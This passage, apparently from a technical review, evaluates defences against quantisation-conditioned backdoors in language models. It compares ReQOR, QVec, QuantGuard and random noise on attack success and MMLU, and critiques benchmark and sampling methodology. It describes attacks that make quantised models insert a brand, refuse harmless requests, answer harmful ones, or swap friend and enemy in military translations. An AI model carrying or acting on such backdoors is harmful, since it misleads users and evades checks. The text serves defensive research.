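With 32 directions, ReQOR adds 3.2% to the size of the quantised model. The full version adds 74%, which removes much of the reason for quantising. Storing the original models at 16 bits per weight would take half of 9.74 GiB, or about 4.87 GiB, slightly less than full ReQOR. People commonly run language models at 16 bits, and these backdoors target the coarser 8-bit and 4-bit formats. A user with enough memory for the full repair could therefore probably avoid the backdoor by running the 16-bit model.

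More directions are not always worth the space. For a backdoor that inserts a brand name into the answers of Qwen2.5-3B, the first 32 directions provided nearly all the benefit:

| Directions per module | ASR | MMLU | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 22.0% | 61.3% | 2.88 GiB |
| 32 | 0.4% | 63.5% | 2.99 GiB |
| 64 | 0.2% | 63.5% | 3.10 GiB |
| 128 | 0.4% | 63.5% | 3.33 GiB |
| 256 | 0.4% | 63.8% | 3.77 GiB |
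| All | 0% | 63.9% | 5.48 GiB |

For the harder backdoors, where 32 directions left an ASR of up to 10.9%, a defender may want a larger adapter. Using fewer calibration prompts can limit its size, since fewer prompts reveal fewer directions. On Qwen2.5-3B, the full adapter averaged 2,653 MiB with 50 prompts and 570 MiB with 10. The average ASR over three backdoors and three formats was 0.4% with 50 prompts and 0.8% with 10. However, all three backdoors came from the attack by Egashira and colleagues, and ten prompts might miss directions that matter against other attacks.

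## Measuring security against usefulness in compressed models

Researchers who test repairs for quantised models choose the attacks, the benchmarks, the strength of each repair and the baseline model. Each choice can change which repair looks best.

### One comparison of six methods

Seo and colleagues, who developed ReQOR, compared it with five other methods on four models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used three attacks: the one by Egashira and colleagues and two later ones, Q-Misalign and ACL. Each attack planted one of three behaviours that appeared only after quantisation: mentioning McDonald's in answers, refusing harmless requests or answering harmful ones. Testing each case in three compression formats (8-bit, NF4 and FP4) gave 108 combinations, of which they excluded one because its full-precision model already misbehaved.

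Each test used 150 prompts. For the first behaviour, an attack succeeded if the response contained the string "McDonald's". For the other two, a language model judged whether the response was a refusal or gave real help with a harmful request. Seo and colleagues measured utility with MMLU and TruthfulQA.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B. The average attack success rate (ASR) covers all attacks, behaviours and formats. The highest ASR is for the worst pairing of attack and behaviour, averaged over the formats.

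| Version | Average ASR | Highest ASR | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 2.6% | 14.9% | 64.36% | 52.32% |
| Quantised, no repair | 48.7% | 88.2% | 60.70% | 49.54% |
| Noise, s = 0.0001 | 7.2% | 33.1% | 61.79% | 50.87% |
| Noise, s = 0.001 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 60.19% | 51.55% |
| QVec | 1.2% | 4.2% | 55.15% | 49.32% |
| FlipGuard | 5.9% | 22.7% | 57.85% | 49.76% |
| QuantGuard | 0.9% | 3.8% | 61.14% | 51.29% |
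| L²QER | 24.2% | 53.1% | 63.44% | 52.18% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 1.8% | 5.6% | 62.44% | 51.01% |
| ReQOR, full | 0.7% | 3.8% | 63.67% | 51.57% |

Seo and colleagues adapted L²QER, a method for recovering accuracy after quantisation, for this comparison. It gave the second-highest MMLU score of any repair but left about half of the original ASR, so recovering accuracy does not necessarily remove a backdoor. The stronger noise, QVec, QuantGuard and both versions of ReQOR all reduced the average ASR to below 2%, but their MMLU scores differed much more.

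The results for all four models show larger differences in security. Here the highest ASR is for the worst pairing on any model, and the MMLU column gives the range of average changes compared with the unrepaired quantised models:

| Repair | Highest ASR | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, s = 0.0001 | 47.56% | +0.48 to +2.74 |
| Noise, s = 0.001 | 10.89% | −2.68 to +0.72 |
| QVec | 6.22% | −11.44 to −4.87 |
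| FlipGuard | 33.11% | −2.86 to −0.38 |
| QuantGuard | 63.00% | −0.30 to +1.41 |
| L²QER | 60.89% | +1.11 to +2.98 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 11.78% | +0.50 to +2.31 |
| ReQOR, full | 11.34% | +0.89 to +3.20 |

Seo and colleagues conclude that ReQOR offers the best balance, and the table supports this. But a defender who cared only about reducing ASR would choose QVec, which has the lowest ASR but also the largest loss of ability.

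The researchers compared their own method with rivals whose settings they chose themselves. They took these settings from the original papers and, as with ReQOR, used the same ones throughout. This avoids tuning on attack results, but it puts methods designed to be adjusted for each model at a disadvantage.

### What the averages hide

The loss of general ability from QVec depends heavily on the compression format. On Qwen2.5-3B, QVec lowered the average MMLU score by 0.6 points in the 8-bit format, 8.1 points in NF4 and 8.0 points in FP4. The overall loss of 5.55 points therefore greatly overstates the loss in the 8-bit format and understates it in both 4-bit formats.

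One of the Qwen2.5-3B models answered 87% of harmful requests after NF4 quantisation. QVec reduced this to zero, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.9% to 24.5%, which is no better than guessing. On Gemma-2-2B, the MMLU score after QVec was below 30% in 11 of the 26 cases.

A single test can also change the sign of an average. With noise of 0.001, Qwen2.5-3B's average MMLU score fell by half a point because its score in one FP4 test dropped from 59.9% to 31.7%. Without that test, the average would have risen by about half a point. The noise is random, so another draw might not have caused the drop. A defender faces the same risk unless they check the result and try again if the score has fallen.

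ReQOR also does badly in some cases. On an 8-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B that refused harmless requests, the full version left an ASR of 30.7%, compared with 1.3% for QuantGuard and 3.3% for QVec. QuantGuard's worst result, the 63% in the table, came from Gemma-2-2B models that answered harmful requests. Full ReQOR left an ASR of 0% on those models. No repair was best in every test, so the ranking depends partly on how many tests of each kind the researchers included.

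Two of those Gemma-2-2B models already scored only about 25% on MMLU at full precision, compared with 56.6% for the clean model. The NF4-quantised version of one scored 32.9% without repair and 24.5% after full ReQOR. This counts as a loss of more than eight points, although the repair only returned the score to roughly its full-precision level.

### An attack that works differently

All three attacks in the main comparison rely on keeping each weight within its rounding interval. A repair that disturbs the rounding can therefore work against all of them, so the 107 combinations are weaker evidence of general protection than their number suggests.

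Seo and colleagues therefore added the outlier-injection attack that Zhan and colleagues published in 2026, in which rounding disables a part of the network that suppresses the malicious behaviour. The test used Qwen2.5-3B for inserting the brand name, Llama-3.2-3B for refusing harmless requests and Qwen2.5-7B for answering harmful ones. The attack worked in eight of the nine combinations of model and format. These are the averages for those eight:

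| Version | ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before quantisation | 0% | 64.50% |
| Quantised, no repair | 68.17% | 63.40% |
| Noise, s = 0.001 | 58.67% | 62.02% |
| QVec | 65.58% | 62.25% |
| QuantGuard | 69.42% | 63.29% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 6.92% | 63.58% |
| ReQOR, full | 0.33% | 63.95% |

Of ReQOR's competitors, these three had the lowest average ASRs in the main comparison, but all three largely failed here. Their MMLU scores stayed within 1.4 points of the unrepaired model's, so a defender who checked only MMLU would have missed the failure.

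The small version of ReQOR was also less reliable than its average suggests. On Qwen2.5-7B, it left an ASR of 22.0% in NF4 and 28.7% in FP4, while the full version left at most 1.3%.

QVec did well against the outlier attack that its designers tested, so the same repair can work against one attack that uses extreme weights and fail against another.

### QVec in its designers' own tests

Yang and colleagues describe QVec as preserving utility, which is hard to reconcile with the losses that Seo and colleagues measured. Yang and colleagues' own results partly explain the disagreement, because the loss varied by format. On a Gemma-2B model that inserted a brand name, QVec reduced the rate of insertion to 0.07% in the 8-bit, FP4 and NF4 formats, the same as at full precision. The MMLU score fell from 39.3% to 38.2% in the 8-bit format and from 35.5% to 34.5% in FP4, but from 38.9% to 31.9% in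 NF4.

Guessing scores 25%, so a drop of seven points is larger than it looks. The NF4 model was 13.9 points above chance before the repair and 6.9 points above it afterward, which means QVec removed about half of the knowledge the test could detect. It is reasonable to say that QVec preserved utility in the other two formats, but not in NF4.

On a Gemma-2B model that refused harmless requests, random noise sometimes did better than QVec. In FP4, QVec reduced the refusal rate from 60.7% to 10.3% and the MMLU score from 33.3% to 30.1%. Noise of 0.001 did better on both measures, with a refusal rate of 3.7% and an MMLU score of 32.8%.

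The two papers also set QVec's strength, α, differently. Seo and colleagues fixed it at 0.3, whereas Yang and colleagues searched for the value that gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) while meeting an accuracy limit. Requiring models to keep 95% of their MMLU score would have ruled out both the drop from 63.9% to 24.5% on Qwen2.5-3B and the designers' own NF4 result, which kept only 82%.

A defender who doesn't know the attack can measure the model's accuracy but not the attack success rate (ASR). A fairer test of QVec would therefore choose the largest α that keeps accuracy within the limit, and measure the ASR only afterwards.

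It is unclear whether the published image results follow the search as described. A 95% limit allows every α that a 98% limit allows, so a search for the lowest ASR should do at least as well under the 95% limit. But on a 4-bit MobileNetV2 for Tiny-ImageNet, QVec left an ASR of 12.9% with the 95% limit and 1.7% with the 98% limit. The search may have used different images from the final test, or it may not have used the ASR at all, so readers can't tell how much the good results depend on attack examples.

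### Tests that cannot show forgetting

MMLU cannot show whether a repair damaged a model's general knowledge if the model already scored near chance. Yang and colleagues also tested QVec on StarCoder-1B, a small programming model that they had attacked so that it wrote vulnerable code after quantisation. Every version, including the full-precision ones, scored between 24.7% and 26.2% on MMLU, where random guessing scores about 25%. A repair could have erased all of the model's general knowledge without lowering that score.

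Programming tests are more informative for this model. When the model was quantised to NF4, QVec lowered its HumanEval score from 13.9% to 10.6%, and its score on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, from 27.4% to 19.8%. The full-precision model scored 11.4% on HumanEval and 20.3% on MBPP. QVec therefore reduced the quantised model's programming ability somewhat, but left it close to that of the full-precision model.

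Which repair looks better on security also depends on whether the goal is to restore the full-precision model's behaviour or to make its code more secure. In the 8-bit format, the share of StarCoder-1B's code without detected vulnerabilities was 2.7% before repair, 48.4% after noise and 77% after QVec. Yang and colleagues count this against noise. But the full-precision model scored 49%, so noise almost exactly restored the original level of security, while QVec raised it well above that level. In the 4-bit formats, noise fell 10 to 16 points short of the full-precision score, and QVec exceeded it by 9 to 13.

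A less obvious weakness of TruthfulQA is that a ruined model can score as well as a working one. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, noise of 0.01 ruined all 27 attacked copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, leaving MMLU scores between 22.9% and 26.2%. The same copies scored between 47.3% and 51.3% on TruthfulQA, slightly above the clean full-precision model's 46.6%. The clean model probably already scored close to what random answers would earn, so its score had little room to fall.

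When QVec reduced a Qwen2.5-3B model to chance accuracy on MMLU, the model's TruthfulQA score also rose, from 32.4% to 47.5%. The steady TruthfulQA scores in the first table are therefore weak evidence that a repair preserved general abilities. Researchers can check a benchmark for this problem by deliberately ruining a model and seeing whether the score falls.

### Gains and losses depend on the baseline

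Full ReQOR gave Qwen2.5-3B an average MMLU score of 63.67%. Whether that is a gain or a loss depends on the model used for comparison:

| Compared with | MMLU | Difference for full ReQOR |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked model, quantised | 60.70% | +2.97 |
| Clean model, quantised | 62.67% | +1.00 |
| Attacked model, full precision | 64.36% | −0.69 |
| Clean model, full precision | 65.50% | −1.83 |

The first comparison matters most to someone who has to run a quantised model and has only the attacked one. The third shows how much ability the user still gives up by quantising. Researchers who have a clean copy can use the second and fourth to separate the effects of the attack from those of quantisation.

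Most of the 2.97-point gain is probably unrelated to the backdoor. When Seo and colleagues applied full ReQOR to the clean Qwen2.5-3B, the average score rose by 2.22 points, from 62.67% to 64.89%. That gain comes from ReQOR's adapter, so comparing ReQOR with QVec or QuantGuard on MMLU alone leaves out the extra memory it needs for its advantage.

### What a low ASR can hide

A low attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show that useful answers have replaced the malicious ones. With noise of 0.01, Qwen2.5-3B had an ASR of zero in all 27 tests, but its average MMLU score was 24%.

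A repair can also change the wording of the malicious behaviour without removing its effect. For example, a backdoor might make a model reply "This topic is closed." A test that searches for this sentence would miss "Sorry, that subject is off limits", although the user still gets no answer. If the repaired model responds to 100 triggered prompts with the original sentence 5 times, some other refusal 60 times and a proper answer 35 times, the test would give an attack success rate (ASR) of 5%, even though the backdoor still prevents 65 answers.

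This kind of ASR can also mislead a defender choosing between repairs. A second repair might leave the original sentence in 15 responses but produce 80 proper answers. Its ASR would be three times as high, but the repaired model would be much more useful.

A better measure compares the rate of good answers on triggered prompts with the model's usual rate. If the model normally answers 90 of 100 ordinary prompts well, the first repair restores 35/90, or 39%, of its normal performance, and the second restores 89%. For a quantisation-conditioned backdoor, the usual rate would be the full-precision model's rate on the same prompts.

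The tests by Seo and colleagues are only partly open to this criticism. Their judge recognises refusals in any wording but doesn't check whether the other responses are any good. Their search for "McDonald's" would miss a model that had switched to promoting another restaurant, and can also count harmless mentions. One group of full-precision Gemma-2-2B models mentioned the brand in 0.67% of responses on average.

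An attack success rate below the full-precision model's can also mean that the restoration was imperfect. One full-precision Qwen2.5-3B model, attacked with ACL, answered 23% of harmful requests, while the 8-bit version repaired with full ReQOR answered none. The repaired model is safer, but it does not behave exactly like the full-precision one. Measuring the KL divergence between the two on benign prompts could show whether ordinary answers also changed.

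### How much 150 prompts can show

Zero successes in 150 trials does not prove that the true rate is zero. If a backdoor appears in a share p of responses and the trials are independent, the probability of never seeing it is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.020.

A true rate of 2% is therefore still compatible with the result. At that rate, a service that handled a million similar requests could give 20,000 malicious responses. Finding no successes in 1,500 trials would lower the limit to about 0.2%, but that limit would still apply only to prompts like those in the test.

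Small differences between good repairs mean little at this sample size. On Qwen2.5-3B, the average ASR was 0.7% for full ReQOR and 0.9% for QuantGuard, or 27 and 36 malicious responses out of 4,050. If the responses were independent, chance could easily produce that difference. By contrast, the difference between QuantGuard and ReQOR under outlier injection is far too large to be due to chance.

Choosing a setting by its measured ASR biases the reported ASR downward. Suppose a researcher tries a repair at five strengths, each with a true ASR of 1%. Each has a 22% chance of showing no successful attacks in 150 trials. If the errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of the five will show none, and the researcher would then report an ASR of zero. Testing the chosen setting on new prompts removes this bias.

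Training the same attack again could produce different weights and make the backdoor easier or harder to remove. Testing with more prompts would not measure this variation between attacked models, so researchers have to repeat the attack as well as the test.

### Testing the version that people run

A defence that works at full precision may fail on the quantised model. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested this for five defences against ordinary backdoors. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German traffic signs, with a small white square in the corner of the image as the trigger. They used all five defences to detect the backdoor, including Fine-Pruning, which is usually used to remove one.

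In the 8-bit versions, no defence detected the backdoor, although the attack success rates were 99.8% and 99.4%. Four of the five defences had already failed at full precision, where only Neural Cleanse worked. For each label, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the network choose that label, and it flags a label that needs an unusually small change. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, the attacker's label needed a change of size 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. On the 8-bit network, every label needed a change of exactly 27.9.

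The software may explain these results better than quantisation does. Pandey and Ye used a PyTorch function that by default converts a network's linear layers but not its convolutions, and ResNet-18 has only one linear layer. The 8-bit networks were therefore probably almost identical to the originals, which would explain why their accuracy and ASR did not change at all. Neural Cleanse also needs gradients, which PyTorch's quantised layers generally don't provide, so its search may have stopped working. A defender with the full-precision model can avoid this problem by running a gradient-based detector before quantising.

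That order would not help against a quantisation-conditioned backdoor, which is dormant at full precision. The defender has to test the quantised model, and the choice of format matters. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, built attacks for an 8-bit format and checked whether they still worked in others. Two of their models translated military messages from English to Ukrainian, and the backdoor swapped words for friend and enemy. At full precision, neither model made any such swaps. These are the shares of relevant words swapped after quantisation:

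| Translation model | 8-bit | NF4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 84.0% | 46.3% | 5.1% |
| M2M100-1.2B | 86.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% |

Testing M2M100 only in NF4 would have missed most of the danger of running it in the 8-bit format. Switching formats is also an unreliable repair, since the attack kept more than half of its strength on NLLB in NF4. An attacker can make it even less reliable by leaving the embeddings and output layer out of the training that hides the backdoor. When Dardini and colleagues did this, the share of swapped words in NF4 rose from 46.3% to 71.8% for NLLB, though only from 5.5% to 7.3% for M2M100.

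Their other two models, with about a billion weights each, summarised political texts and leaned to the right after quantisation. The researchers measured this lean with a likelihood ratio in which 1 is neutral and higher values favour the attacker's side. For Llama-3.2-1B, the ratio was 1.288 in the 8-bit format and 0.877 in NF4. Because 0.877 is below neutral, none of the attack survived in NF4, although dividing 0.877 by 1.288 would suggest that 68% of it did. The paper gives both calculations and recommends the one that takes the neutral point into account.

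These results are less precise than they look. Dardini and colleagues ran each experiment once, and they report 56.0% for NLLB in the 8-bit format in the main translation test but 84.0% in the comparison of formats. They also tested a fourth format, INT4, whose results match those for FP4 to three decimal places on all four models. Two different rounding grids are unlikely to match that closely, so both labels may refer to the same format.

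Dardini and colleagues recommend checking the exact version of a model that people will use, and their results support this. But such a check finds a backdoor only if it tests the behaviour that the backdoor changes. A general translation score, for example, would not reveal that a model had confused friends with enemies in a few important sentences.

### Why a curve is better than one point

Most repairs have a setting that makes them stronger or weaker. A single result shows one compromise between security and usefulness, while a curve shows which compromises are possible. Seo and colleagues tested noise at three levels, which gives a rough curve for Qwen2.5-3B:

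| Noise level s | Average ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 60.7% |
| 0.0001 | 7.2% | 61.8% |
| 0.001 | 1.2% | 60.2% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 24.2% |

The result at 0.001 alone would not show that noise ten times weaker already removes most of the backdoor, or that noise ten times stronger ruins the model. Full ReQOR has an ASR of 0.7% and an MMLU score of 63.7%. Its MMLU score is higher than the score at every noise level in the table, and its ASR is lower than at all but the level that ruins the model. Its advantage over noise therefore doesn't depend on which of these levels the researchers picked.

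The case against QVec is weaker because it rests on a single strength, α = 0.3. At that setting, QVec had the same average ASR as noise of 0.001 and scored five points lower on MMLU. A smaller α might have kept most of the security with a much smaller drop in MMLU score, or it might have left the backdoor in place. Yang and colleagues found that QVec's setting affected both accuracy and ASR on an image classifier, a 4-bit MobileNetV2 for CIFAR-10. QVec left 87.5% accuracy and an ASR of 9.3% with the 95% limit, compared with 90.9% accuracy and an ASR of 18.2% with the 98% limit.

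Curves can also cross, in which case neither repair is better overall. Here is an invented example with two strengths of each repair:

| Repair | Weak setting: ASR / MMLU | Strong setting: ASR / MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% / 60% | 1% / 54% |
| B | 8% / 59% | 5% / 58% |

A defender who can't accept an ASR above 2% needs the strong setting of A. One who can't let MMLU fall below 58% would choose B, because the weak setting of A leaves more of the backdoor than B does. A paper that reported only the strong settings would make A look more secure than B, and reporting only the weak settings would reverse that ranking.

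A defender who doesn't know the attack can measure how a repair changes the model's abilities, but not how it changes the ASR. A practical rule is to use the strongest setting that lowers no test score by more than, say, one point, across several tests that include one for programming. Researchers can evaluate this rule by fixing it in advance, applying it to many attacked models and only then measuring the ASR. They should include attacks that played no part in developing the repair, and report each format separately. On Qwen2.5-3B, a limit of one point would have allowed QVec at α = 0.3 for the average 8-bit model but not for the average model in either 4-bit format.
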